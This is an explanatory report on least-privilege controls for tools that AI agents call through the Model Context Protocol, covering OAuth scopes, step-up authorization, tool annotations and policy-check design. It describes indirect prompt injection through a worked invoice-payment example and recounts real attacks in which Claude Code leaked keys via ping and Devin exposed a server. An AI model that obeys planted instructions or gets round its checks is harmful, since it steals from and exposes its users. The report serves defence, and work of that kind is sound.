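# Least-privilege rules for the tools an AI agent can call through the Model Context Protocol

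## How an agent calls tools, and why its permissions matter

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software. The model produces only text. A program around the model reads that text, carries out any requested action, such as searching a mailbox or paying a bill, and returns the outcome to the model, which then produces its next step. Each available action is a tool, and each request to use one is a tool call. Some of the text an agent reads comes from strangers and can change which tools the agent calls.

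Least privilege is the old computer security principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its current task. For an agent, this means limiting which tools it can call and which argument values those tools accept, and setting rules for who decides and what happens by default.

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard through which AI applications discover and call tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between that month and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated builds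 fetch the same package repeatedly, but the standard is clearly in wide use.

Suppose an office assistant has four tools. `read_inbox` returns the user's email, `get_invoice` returns the text of an invoice, `send_email(to, body)` sends a message, and `pay_invoice(payee_id, amount)` makes a payment. The user asks the assistant to pay this month's 180-dollar invoice from Alder Supplies, which is payee 4471 in the payment system, and to email a confirmation to a colleague, Priya. But an attacker has added a paragraph to the invoice for any AI system that reads it. In that paragraph, the attacker claims that Alder has changed banks and tells the assistant to pay 4,800 dollars to payee 9020 and send the contents of the inbox to an outside address. Payee 9020 is an account the attacker opened as a supplier some months ago.

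### One call, step by step

MCP calls the assistant application the host. The host connects to servers, which offer and run tools, and creates one client for each server. If a mail server offers `read_inbox` and `send_email`, and an accounting server offers the other two, the host runs two clients. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policies, handles the user's consent and keeps the full conversation. Each server receives only the context it needs and should not be able to "see into" other servers.

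A client begins by sending its server a `tools/list` request. The server answers with a definition of each tool: a name, a description in ordinary language, and a JSON Schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the fields that the arguments must contain and the type of each. For the payment tool the definition might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "description": "Pay a registered supplier",
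  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payee_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["payee_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The host places these definitions in the model's context, which is all the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. To pay Alder, the model writes a tool name and a set of arguments. The host passes them to the right client, which sends the server a `tools/call` request (without, in this shortened form, the metadata that every request must carry):

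```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": { "payee_id": "4471", "amount": 180 }
  }
}
```

The server runs the tool and returns a result, and the host adds that result to the context. Failures come back the same way. *Tools* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, recommends that clients pass error messages such as "value out of range" to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again.

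Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, describe the whole process as a loop. At each step the agent runs the model on its entire context. If the output is a tool call, the agent makes the call and appends the result, so that

new context = old context + call + result,

and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer for the user.

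The schema above constrains only the form of a call, so a payment of 4,800 dollars to payee 9020 is as valid as one of 180 dollars to payee 4471. The accounting server is also poorly placed to catch the difference. It could compare the amount with its own invoice records, but it cannot access the user's original request because the conversation stays with the host. Since the July 2026 version of the protocol, each request also stands alone, with no server-side session linking one call to the next.

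A person could catch a bad tool call before it runs. The Model Context Protocol specification says that a human should always be able to deny a call, and that the client should show the user the arguments before sending them. But these are recommendations, and the protocol doesn't prescribe how users and tools interact. A host can therefore follow the binding rules and still run every call the model makes without asking anyone.

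### How a stranger's text steers the next call

When the assistant calls `get_invoice`, the whole invoice enters the context, including the attacker's paragraph. The model then produces its next step from the user's request, the tool definitions and the attacker's instructions. If the model follows the attacker's instructions, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the attacker never deals with the assistant and only has to write something that the assistant will later read.

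Ordinary computers can block the equivalent attack on programs by marking a region of memory as data, which stops the processor from running anything there as code. Language models have no such marking. Kim and colleagues point out that every piece of the input can contribute to the output, so anything in the context may influence the next action. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions in tool results, which makes a successful attack less likely but still possible.

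A blanket ban on following instructions in retrieved text would also block behaviour that users want. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise an issue in a software tracker, finds on the page that the issue depends on another one, and sensibly reads both. Tool descriptions are also outside instructions, and an agent that ignored them could not use its tools. The paper distinguishes a welcome adjustment from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

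The attack can also work without an embedded instruction, which Kim and colleagues call data injection. The attacker could drop the paragraph about changed banks and print 9020 in the box where Alder's payee number belongs. An assistant that disregards every embedded command would still copy the number into `pay_invoice`, because reading payment details off an invoice is part of its job. Even a perfect filter for hidden commands would not prevent this.

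MCP's separation between servers doesn't help much here either. The accounting server has no access to the mail server, but the model reads what the accounting server returns and writes what the mail server receives, so text in an invoice can determine who receives an email.

Christodorescu and colleagues collected eleven attacks on real products from 2024 and 2025, several of which depended on what the agent was permitted to do. In one, an attacker hid a prompt in a code file that made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, read secret keys from a configuration file. The agent then ran `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable, on an address containing the keys, and looking up that address sent them to the attacker. Anthropic had required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but had overlooked `ping`. In another attack, a web page got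 the coding agent Devin to start a web server for its own files and then open that server to the internet with `expose_port`, a tool Devin's makers had included for testing. Both tools worked as designed, but the agents could give them arguments that their tasks did not require.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the classical principles for this kind of problem in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Christodorescu and colleagues restate them in terms of a policy, which is the set of rules that determine which requests are allowed, and a trusted component that applies the policy to an untrusted program. For an agent, the untrusted program is the model together with whatever it has read, and the trusted component is a policy check, which is code outside the model that examines each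 tool call before it runs.

- **Least privilege:** the policy grants the minimum that the program needs in order to function. The Alder task needs `get_invoice`, one payment of 180 dollars to payee 4471, and one email to Priya. It has no need of `read_inbox`.
- **Deny by default:** the check refuses any request that the policy does not explicitly list. If an administrator adds a fifth tool tomorrow, the assistant cannot use it until someone writes a rule for it.
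- **Complete mediation:** the check examines every single request and does not rely on its memory of an earlier approval, since circumstances may have changed in between. Permission for one payment to Alder does not cover the next one.

These principles are meant to prevent a failure that Norm Hardy named the confused deputy in 1988. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for a person who lacks it. The attacker in the example cannot log in to the company's payment system, but the assistant can, and it pays 4,800 dollars because the attacker asked. No one steals a password, and the accounting server receives a valid request from a known client.

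Surapani and colleagues argue that indirect prompt injection is best understood as a failure of authorization. A user who asks an agent to read an invoice has not authorized it to follow instructions in the invoice. The researchers conclude that an attack's severity depends on how much authority the agent holds when the attack happens, not on how clever the injected text is. That seems right, and it explains why so much work on agent security concerns permissions. A crude injection can do more harm through an agent that can pay anyone than a clever one can through an agent that can only read the weather.

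Most agents hold far more authority than any one task requires. Christodorescu and colleagues find that an agent typically has uniform access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. Kim and colleagues describe current agents as a single party with full access to all tools and data, even when an attacker may be in control. Such an agent breaks all three principles above. The assistant can read the inbox during a payment task, it can do anything that nobody has forbidden, and the only check on the model's output before it reaches the server is on the format of the arguments.

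One reason is that the older principles assumed a fixed program. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does, picks permissions to match, and shows them to the user at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has no equivalent code, and the permissions it needs depend on a task that is unknown until the user types it. OpenAI advises users of its ChatGPT agent to switch on only the connectors that the current task needs, which Christodorescu and colleagues describe as least privilege by hand. In the Alder case, this would protect the inbox but not the money, because the task needs `pay_invoice`, which accepts any payee. Least privilege therefore also has to limit the arguments an agent can pass to the tools it keeps.

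### What to assume about the attacker

A policy check is most useful if it still works even when an attacker controls the model. It should therefore be judged under a pessimistic threat model, in which the attacker can write any text that a tool might return and can use that text to make the model write any tool names and arguments. The attacker cannot change the user's request, the policy or the code that applies it. The measure is which calls still go through under these conditions.

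Current models often resist injected text, so the assumption overstates the danger of a single attempt, but attackers can make many. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a guard that correctly refuses 99 percent of the time, and point out that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1 percent. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Surapani and colleagues therefore say that the model's output should be treated as an input to the authorization decision and never as the decision itself.

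Kim and colleagues also assume that the user is honest but not a security expert, and that the tools do what their developers intended. Surapani and colleagues consider more adversaries, including a server operator who lies in tool descriptions and an insider who hands out overly broad credentials.

Tight permissions greatly reduce the damage an attacker can do, but they don't eliminate it. With uniform access, an office assistant fully steered by an attacker can send the entire inbox to any address and pay any amount to any registered payee, any number of times. If the policy allows only what the Alder task needs, the assistant can only pay Alder the 180 dollars the company already owes and email Priya. The attacker still controls the body of that email, which could carry a false account number or a malicious link.

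### Measuring attacks and useful work

Researchers compare defences by attack success rate and utility. Attack success rate is the share of test attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate test tasks that the agent completes. Neither measure is enough to judge a defence on its own, since an agent with no tools has an attack success rate of zero but can't complete tasks that need them.

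Most later papers measure both on AgentDojo, a test bed that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates settings such as a bank account or an office workspace with email and a calendar. Each attack test gives the agent a user's task and working tools, and plants an attacker's instructions in data that one of the tools will return. Code then checks the simulated setting to see whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The standard attacks are fixed texts that do not adapt to the defence, so a low attack success rate on AgentDojo is weaker evidence than it looks. The results also show that a defence can reduce how much work an agent finishes. Kim and colleagues report that their own defence cut the share of tasks with a successful attack to zero. Their combined score, which measures an agent's performance while it withstands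 attacks, rose from 27.84 percent for an ordinary agent to 55.67 percent. The remaining shortfall is presumably work that the agent failed to finish.

### Five places to put the limits

Researchers and developers broadly agree that agents need narrower permissions, but disagree about where to place the limits. Some rely on the protocol's scopes, which are named permissions attached to an access token, and its annotations, which are a server's own unverified labels for its tools. Others have a developer or administrator write fixed rules in advance about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. Since the person writing fixed rules can't know that today's job is to pay Alder 180 dollars, some researchers have a model write a new policy for each request and discard it afterwards. Others check where each argument came from, so that a payee number is allowed if it comes from the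 company's register but not if it comes from the text of an invoice. Still others rely mainly on training the model to resist injected text or on restricting the environment where its tools run.

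## Limits set by the protocol: scopes and tool annotations

Different companies make the hosts, servers and login systems that an agent depends on. A rule in the shared standard applies to everyone who implements it, whereas a safeguard that one company invents protects only its own customers. The Model Context Protocol project released its 28 July 2026 specification and updated the main development kits for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# on the same day, so developers could get most of the new rules by upgrading a package and rewriting some code.

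Some safeguards work only if several parties adopt them together. For example, limiting a credential to the accounting server requires the client to name that server when requesting the credential, the login system to record the name, and the server to check it. Because this check happens outside the model, an attacker who controls everything the model writes can make it request a payment but cannot add a missing permission to the credential.

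MCP uses scopes to limit access. It also has tool annotations, which describe what a tool does but don't stop it from doing anything else.

### How a client gets its permissions

MCP uses OAuth for authorization, the standard behind web pages that ask whether an app may use your account. An authorization server asks the user for consent and then issues an access token, a string that the client attaches to each request as proof of permission. The token's scopes determine what the client may do with it.

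Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* makes all of this optional. Servers that clients reach over HTTP should follow the OAuth procedure if they support authorization. Local servers, which run on the user's computer and exchange text with the host through standard input and output, should not follow it and should instead take their credentials from the environment, typically a key that the user has saved in a settings file. With a local accounting server, there would be no consent page or scope request, and the assistant could do whatever the saved key allows.

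Suppose instead that the accounting server is on the web and uses two scopes, `invoices:read` and `payments:write`. The assistant's client starts without a token and tries to read the Alder invoice.

1. The server refuses with status code 401. Its reply should include the scope that the request needs, here `invoices:read`, and the address of a metadata document.
2. The client reads that document to find the authorization server, and registers there or uses an identity it already has.
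3. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser, passing along the scope and the accounting server's address. The user approves.
4. The authorization server returns a code. If the response names its issuer, the client checks the name against the one it recorded earlier, and then exchanges the code for a token.
5. The client repeats its original request with the token attached.

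If the 401 reply names no scope, the Model Context Protocol specification says the client should request every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list in the server's metadata. This list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but a developer can put every scope in it. The assistant would then request `payments:write` on first contact, before anyone had mentioned a payment. If the list is missing too, the client names no scope and the authorization server decides what to grant.

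The Model Context Protocol specification also allows a server to return only the tools that the scopes in the client's token permit. A client with only `invoices:read` would then never receive the definition of `pay_invoice`, so the model would not have it in its context.

Each token is valid for only one server. The accounting server must reject tokens that the authorization server issued for other servers, and must not pass the assistant's token on to another service. Without these rules, a dishonest mail server could present the assistant's token to the accounting server and pay bills in the user's name. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the July revision as a hardening pass that turned lessons from such confused-deputy failures into requirements.

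These rules stop servers from misusing tokens, but they don't prevent the Alder attack, in which the assistant sends the correct token to the intended server and asks it to pay the wrong supplier.

### Why permissions grow as the agent works

The assistant has now read the invoice and calls `pay_invoice`, but its token carries only `invoices:read`. The server should refuse with status code 403 and list what is missing (shortened here):

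```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="payments:write"
```

The client then begins step-up authorization. It sends the user back to the authorization server to approve a larger set of scopes, receives a new token and retries the call. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the client computes the larger set as a union:

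scopes to request = scopes requested before ∪ scopes in the 403 reply

For the Alder task, the result is `invoices:read` and `payments:write`.

The union prevents a fault that Ahmet Soormally describes in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*. He drew on his work at WunderGraph, which sells software for connecting agents to business data. His test server required `employees:read` for one tool and `employees:write` for another. After each refusal, the official TypeScript SDK replaced the client's old scope with the new one. When the client gained write permission, it lost read permission, so the next read failed and the client swapped write permission back for read. The browser opened for consent each time, in an endless loop.

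The earlier specification tried to avoid this by having servers repeat the scopes that a client already held. Soormally objected that this forced servers to track each client, and that the OAuth rule for such replies covers only the scopes needed for the current request. He proposed that servers describe the operation and clients track the scopes they have accumulated. The July revision divides the work this way. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that supports the protocol, also argues for keeping earlier scopes because agents' tasks can run for a long time and need more privileges as new information comes in.

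The cost is that the set never shrinks. Nothing in the step-up procedure removes a scope, so after *n* refusals the client requests

S₀ ∪ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

where S₀ is the set it began with and each C is the set in one refusal. Suppose the user pays Alder on Monday and on Tuesday asks the assistant to register a new supplier, which needs `suppliers:write`. On Wednesday the user only wants a summary of an invoice. The assistant reads it with a token that can also make payments and create suppliers. If a stranger has planted instructions in Wednesday's invoice, they reach an agent with three days' worth of authority.

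A host can avoid this by starting a fresh authorization for each task or by abandoning the refused call. The specification permits clients to handle the refusal in other ways, although those that act for a user should attempt step-up. The formula also counts scopes that the client *requested*, whether or not the user granted them, so a scope the user declined can reappear on a later consent page.

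A similar problem arises when a user granted a scope long before the agent uses it. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, gives the example of an agent that calls `delete_production_database` with a scope the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the call proceeds. Step-up authorization adds missing scopes but cannot check whether a person is still at the keyboard.

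It is unclear how many servers use fine-grained scopes. In February 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that the editor had no way to approve extra scopes during a session, so users had to log out and start again (gurudatta-stripe, 2026, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*). The person who replied had trouble finding a server that used scopes this way, because all the servers they used granted the full permissions of the user's account. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that the least-privilege part of the procedure was little used at the time.

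### What `payments:write` leaves open

Once the user has approved `payments:write`, the accounting server accepts a payment of 180 dollars to payee 4471. It also accepts a payment of 4,800 dollars to payee 9020, and a second payment of 180 dollars to Alder for the same invoice. All three calls use the same tool and scope. The scope permits a kind of action, and the Alder attack stays within that kind, changing only the payee and the amount.

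The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server make scopes somewhat finer by basing the required scopes on a call's arguments. The accounting server could require an extra scope, say `payments:large`, for payments above 1,000 dollars. The 4,800-dollar payment would then fail at first. The client would ask the user to approve large payments in general, and if the user agreed, that permission would stay in the union of scopes for later calls. A 180-dollar payment to payee 9020 would need no extra scope.

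The developer could put the payment details in the scope name, as in `payments:4471:180`, but that would turn the scope into an approval prompt that is hard to read. The server would work out the required scope from the call it received, so when the misled assistant tried to pay the attacker, the server would require `payments:9020:4800` and the client would ask the user to grant it. OAuth has an extension called Rich Authorization Requests that can describe a single payment with its amount and recipient, but it is not among the standards that MCP's core authorization rules build on.

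MCP has a clearer way to ask about a particular payment. A server can answer a tool call with a request for more input, and the client repeats the call once it has the answer. The accounting server could ask whether the user wants to pay $4,800 to payee 9020. This question shows both the amount and the payee, but the protection depends on whether the user reads it properly. Supabase, a database company, told the MCP project that it wants to use this mechanism before its tools create a paid project or run a query that deletes data.

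### Four labels that servers give their own tools

Tool annotations, part of MCP since March 2025, could help a host decide when to ask such questions. In a March 2026 post, the MCP maintainers explain the four annotations that describe behaviour, the default a client should assume when the server omits one, and what a client might do with each.

| Annotation | What it describes | Default | Possible use by a client |
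|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | false | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether the tool's changes can destroy something, as opposed to only adding | true | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether a repeated call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside entities | true | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

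The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. A client should assume that a tool without annotations changes things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Many servers don't annotate their tools, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The defaults already describe the riskiest case, so an annotation can change a careful client's behavior only by relaxing its checks. For example, a client should already treat an unannotated tool as destructive, so marking it as destructive adds no information. Marking a tool as read-only can reduce the scrutiny it gets, which gives the operator of a malicious server a strong reason to use that label.

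When developers reviewed the original proposal, they mainly disagreed about what clients should do with annotations they can't trust. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what they could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. The compromise was to call all annotations hints, require clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for the C# SDK, is closer to Hosmer's position and states that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

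That leaves open which servers count as trusted. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, most clients trust any server the user has installed. Such clients therefore trust a stranger's package from the internet as much as a company's own accounting server.

The maintainers now separate hints from contracts. A hint helps a client make a decision and remains useful even if some servers get it wrong. A contract has to be true for the protection to work, and the maintainers want contracts in the authorization layer, the transport or the software that runs the tools. For example, if a user needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, they recommend network controls or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs). This division seems right, and under it annotations cannot count as a least-privilege limit and can only help a policy check that gets its guarantees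 elsewhere.

These labels would describe the Alder case poorly even if the server's developer were honest. A payment adds an entry to the accounts and deletes nothing, so a developer could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false for `pay_invoice`, although the money may be impossible to recover. `get_invoice` searches only the company's own records, so a developer might also set its `openWorldHint` to false, even though outsiders write the invoices in those records. Annotations are part of the tool's definition, so they are the same whether a payment goes to Alder or to the attacker. The maintainers add that a tool's risk depends on which other tools the session contains, which a label on one tool cannot show.

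Annotations can still be useful for switching off whole groups of tools. The closest widely used example is the read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server, which about 17 percent of its users enable. For an office assistant that only answers questions about invoices, a similar mode would remove `pay_invoice`, so an attacker couldn't use it to steal money. But the user would have to turn the mode off to pay a bill, and would then lose that protection. In March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts.

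### Proposals for more annotations

The maintainers listed five open proposals in March 2026. One, on trust and sensitivity, came from developers at GitHub and OpenAI who had found gaps while running MCP in their products. Another proposed a broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. The other three each proposed one label: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`.

Demand for tool annotations is uneven. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say that some developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while some large companies want many more annotations than exist. A company that runs both the client and the server can already attach private labels to its tools. But clients from other makers will not recognise those labels, which is the best reason to add new annotations to the standard.

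None had reached the specification by the July revision. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which established a discussion group in April 2026, lists four proposals on its opening agenda, all of them still drafts:

- preflight checks on tools
- trust and sensitivity annotations
- the broad governance set
- model preferences for tools

The group can only make recommendations. In May, Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, the project's index of proposals, listed 32 final and 4 accepted proposals, none of which added a behavioural annotation. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the July changes, includes none either. The group is also discussing labels that vary from call to call and labels on tool results. Either would fit the Alder case better, but if servers supply those labels too, clients will have the same reason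 to doubt them.

### Binding duties and the NSA's criticisms

The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers that offer tools to validate all inputs, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. It recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, validate results before the model reads them, set time limits on calls and keep logs.

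The mandatory requirements therefore apply to the server, which never receives the user's request. The accounting server meets the requirement to validate inputs once it confirms that 9020 is a registered payee and 4,800 is a valid number.

The US National Security Agency criticised how much MCP leaves to implementers. Its guidance document, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), predates the July revision and cites the November 2025 specification. The agency finds that many implementations have no authentication, and that those that have it often fail to distinguish permission to read from permission to create, update or delete. It also objects that MCP has no way to exchange role-based permissions (sets of rights attached to a job such as "accounts clerk") when a connection begins. A server that a user has already approved can often change what it does or which data it reaches without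 further approval.

The NSA says that the core specification does not require any management of token expiry, renewal or revocation. An attacker who steals a token might therefore be able to keep using it. The agency also warns about attackers who take over a session and pose as the legitimate client.

The July revision addresses part of this. It removed protocol-level sessions, which leaves no protocol session ID to steal, and it requires clients to keep refresh tokens (credentials for renewing an access token) confidential. But the authorization server still decides whether to issue refresh tokens, and authorization is still optional. When a server adds a tool, the protocol recommends, but does not require, that it notify clients that have asked for such notices.

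Some of the NSA's complaints concern implementations more than the standard. The agency reports that users gave the GitHub server blanket access to act for them, which could cover reading and writing in both private and public repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy private content into a public repository. Narrower scopes would have reduced the damage. MCP already had a way to request them, but it cannot force developers to define narrow scopes or users to choose them.

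The agency advises adding controls beyond the protocol's own, many of them with ordinary software such as a proxy, a program that inspects traffic between client and server. The July revision makes this easier. Each HTTP request now carries the tool's name in a header, so a company's proxy can block `pay_invoice` without reading the rest of the message. A server's developer can also have clients copy certain arguments into headers. The payee number can be copied because it is text, but the amount in the Alder schema can't, because the Model Context Protocol specification excludes the `number` type. A whole number of cents would be allowed. With both values in headers, a proxy could refuse payee 9020 or any payment above a limit, if someone at the company has written down which payees and amounts are acceptable.

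## Fixed rules on tools and arguments

A company can specify acceptable payees and amounts before the assistant runs, and have ordinary code check every proposed call against them. The people who write these rules can review, debate and test them on sample calls. The code also returns the same result for the same call in the same circumstances, which nobody can guarantee with a language model.

Injected text cannot change these rules, because the code that enforces them receives only the tool name and arguments, not the invoice or other document that contained the text.

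Fixed rules limit an agent only if it cannot edit or bypass them. A coding agent that can write any file on a computer could rewrite a policy stored there. An assistant that can run shell commands might find the accounting system's saved key and send a payment request without calling `pay_invoice`. The administrator therefore has to keep the policy out of reach of the agent's tools and remove or confine any general-purpose tool.

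Every call passes through the host, so it is a natural place for the check. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) describe human approval at the host as the primary defence and often the only one. With fixed rules, the host can allow or deny many calls without asking a person.

### The decision function

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a program that runs agents on a user's own machine and puts a policy check between the model and its tools. They write the check as a function with three possible results:

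D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ the current state and P the policy. PROMPT means that the host asks a person and drops the call if they decline. The state matters because the right decision can change even when the arguments don't. For example, a payment of 180 dollars may be fine in the morning but too much in the afternoon, after several others.

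Each rule in the policy consists of three tests and an outcome. A rule *r* matches a proposed call *p* when all three tests succeed:

match(r, p, Σ) = q_n(name of p) ∧ q_a(arguments of p) ∧ q_s(Σ)

A rule could allow a call if the name is `pay_invoice`, the amount is at most 500 dollars and the agent is not in a read-only mode. A daily limit of 600 dollars doesn't fit this form, because it depends on the sum of the new amount and the amount already paid, and the formula tests arguments and state separately. The function D receives both arguments and state, so a host can still enforce the limit with a test that combines them.

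Some calls are acceptable only under conditions. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extension of MCP in which the policy engine can also return "permit with obligations". In its example, an agent queries a company's sales figures. The engine permits the query but requires the tool service to aggregate the results, remove personal data, and stay within 5,000 rows and five seconds. For the office assistant, `read_inbox` could likewise return only the past week's messages, with account numbers masked. This would limit what an attacker who steers the assistant could steal.

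Hou and colleagues also let policies depend on a risk level, so that a sensitive tool might run only when the risk is below "medium" and a verified human appears in the chain of people and agents behind the request. The calling agent puts the risk level into the request. Their design cryptographically binds this information to the session, which can show who sent it but not whether the risk level is right. If the model can influence that value, an attacker can make it write "low".

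### Which rule applies first

Several rules may match the same call, so their order affects the result. Jin and colleagues apply theirs as follows:

1. Refuse the call if it is on a built-in list of unsafe actions.
2. Refuse it if the agent is in read-only mode and the tool is not marked read-only.
3. Refuse it if any deny rule for the current run matches.
4. Go through the host's own rules in order and return the outcome of the first match.
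5. Do the same with the rules of the current permission mode, such as "read-only" or "full access".
6. If nothing has matched, ask a person if the tool requires confirmation. Otherwise allow the call.

The restrictions for a single run come before the host's general rules so that a broad permission cannot override them. For example, an administrator who normally allows payments up to 500 dollars can forbid all payments during an unattended run. Within the host's own rules, a restriction can still have no effect if the rules are in the wrong order. If "allow all email" comes before "deny email to outside addresses", the check never reaches the denial.

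Step 2 depends on the tools being marked correctly. A server's own `readOnlyHint` annotations are unverified, so the administrator should set the marks by hand.

Step 6 is the weak point. As Jin and colleagues set out their procedure, a call to a known tool that matches no rule goes through unless someone has marked the tool as needing confirmation. They still call the procedure conservative and say that unknown tools, malformed calls and unclear authority all lead to a refusal. Suppose the administrator's only payment rule is "allow payments up to 500 dollars", and the misled assistant proposes 4,800. The rule doesn't match, because the amount is too high. If no mode rule matches either and nobody has marked `pay_invoice` as needing confirmation, the host allows the payment.

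Denying by default is safer than writing rules such as "deny payments above 500 dollars", which require the administrator to think of every harmful call in advance. Mistakes are also easier to notice, because users complain when a legitimate call is refused, while a harmful call that someone forgot to forbid may go unnoticed until money is missing. If a policy contains only allow rules and refuses everything else, the order of the rules also doesn't affect the result.

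In the system that Jin and colleagues describe, an administrator could get this behaviour by adding a final rule that matches every call and refuses it. If this rule came at the end of the host's rules, the mode's rules would never apply, so an administrator who wants to use both sets would need to put it at the end of the mode's rules. The researchers say they have not measured how accurately their system enforces permissions, so this report uses their work only as a clear description of the design.

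The check should also refuse any call with an argument that the policy doesn't mention. Suppose the mail server's developer adds an optional `cc` field to `send_email`. A rule that checks only `to` would accept a message addressed to Priya and copied to the attacker.

Rules also need to identify which server's tool they cover. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers can both offer `send_email`. The specification suggests that a client combining several servers prefix each tool name with a server identifier, but warns that the name a server reports for itself may not be unique. The host should therefore use an identifier that the administrator assigned.

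### Fewer and narrower tools

The simplest rule removes a tool altogether. Kearns (2026), in *MCP in production*, reports GitHub's measurements of its own automated workflows. One server with 40 tools added 10 to 15 kilobytes of definitions to every turn, and removing the unused tools cut 8 to 12 kilobytes from each call to the model without changing what the workflows did. In one workflow that only had to scan local file changes, the agent called `search_repositories` 342 times in a single run, which was 58 percent of its tool calls. Because a model can call irrelevant tools this often without an attacker involved, an administrator has a good reason to remove them even before considering security.

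Hiding a tool from the model doesn't prevent calls to it. Many servers are open source, so an attacker can look up a tool's name and arguments and include them in the injected text. The model can then write a call to a tool that wasn't in its list, and the server will recognise it. Jin and colleagues distinguish registration, which determines which tools the model can see, from authorization, which determines whether a particular call may run. A host that hides `pay_invoice` must also refuse calls to it.

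The July revision limits how servers can hide tools. Previously, a database server could hide its `query` tool until the agent had called `connect_database`. Servers can no longer change the tool list as a side effect of another call, but they can still vary it with the caller's permissions. A host that wants a different set of tools at each stage of a task has to filter the list itself.

Broad tools are hard to write rules for. Kearns compares a single `manage_cart` tool that creates, edits, empties and checks out a shopping cart with four tools that each do one of these jobs. An administrator can allow editing and forbid checkout by name when they are separate tools, but a rule for `manage_cart` has to find the argument that selects the action and interpret it correctly. In the extreme case, a rule for a tool that accepts any database query or shell command would have to parse a whole programming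 language.

Splitting tools adds definitions to the model's context, so it works best combined with hiding tools the agent doesn't need. GitHub combines several of these measures in its agent workflows. It runs its MCP server in read-only mode, sends changes through a separate job with its own permissions, and uses a list at a gateway to decide which tools an agent can see.

### Constraining the arguments

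The `ping` attack on Claude Code worked because the agent could put anything in the address, including secret keys. A short list of permitted addresses would have stopped it. Developers can set such a list with JSON Schema's `enum` keyword wherever an argument has few sensible values. The body of an email is harder to restrict because legitimate messages vary so much. But if the assistant only needs to confirm payments, the developer can replace `send_email` with `send_payment_confirmation(invoice_id, colleague)` and have code write the message from a template. This prevents an attacker from putting the contents of the inbox or a false account number in the message, but it also prevents the assistant from answering colleagues' questions.

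Where listing every allowed value is impractical, developers often use a pattern instead. A JSON Schema pattern matches anywhere in the text unless it is anchored to the beginning and end, so the pattern `4471` also accepts payee 94471.

Numeric arguments need a lower bound as well as an upper one. If the rule for `pay_invoice` only caps the amount at 500 dollars, a payment of minus 400 dollars passes. The accounting system might reject it, but a policy check that adds up the day's payments would subtract 400 dollars from the total and allow an extra 400 dollars in payments later that day.

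The same file path or address can be written in several ways, so the check should convert each one to a standard form before comparing it with the rule. If a rule allows any file whose path begins with `/invoices/`, a check that compares only the text will also allow `/invoices/../payroll/salaries.csv`. The two dots mean "go up one folder", so the computer opens `/payroll/salaries.csv`. The check has to work out the real location, following any links between folders, and pass that location to the tool, because the tool may interpret the original text differently.

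An email rule that looks for `@company.example` anywhere in the recipient field accepts `thief@company.example.attacker.example`, which belongs to the attacker. It also accepts two addresses separated by a comma, even if only one belongs to a colleague. A safer check splits the field into addresses, requires exactly one, and looks up the whole address in the staff directory.

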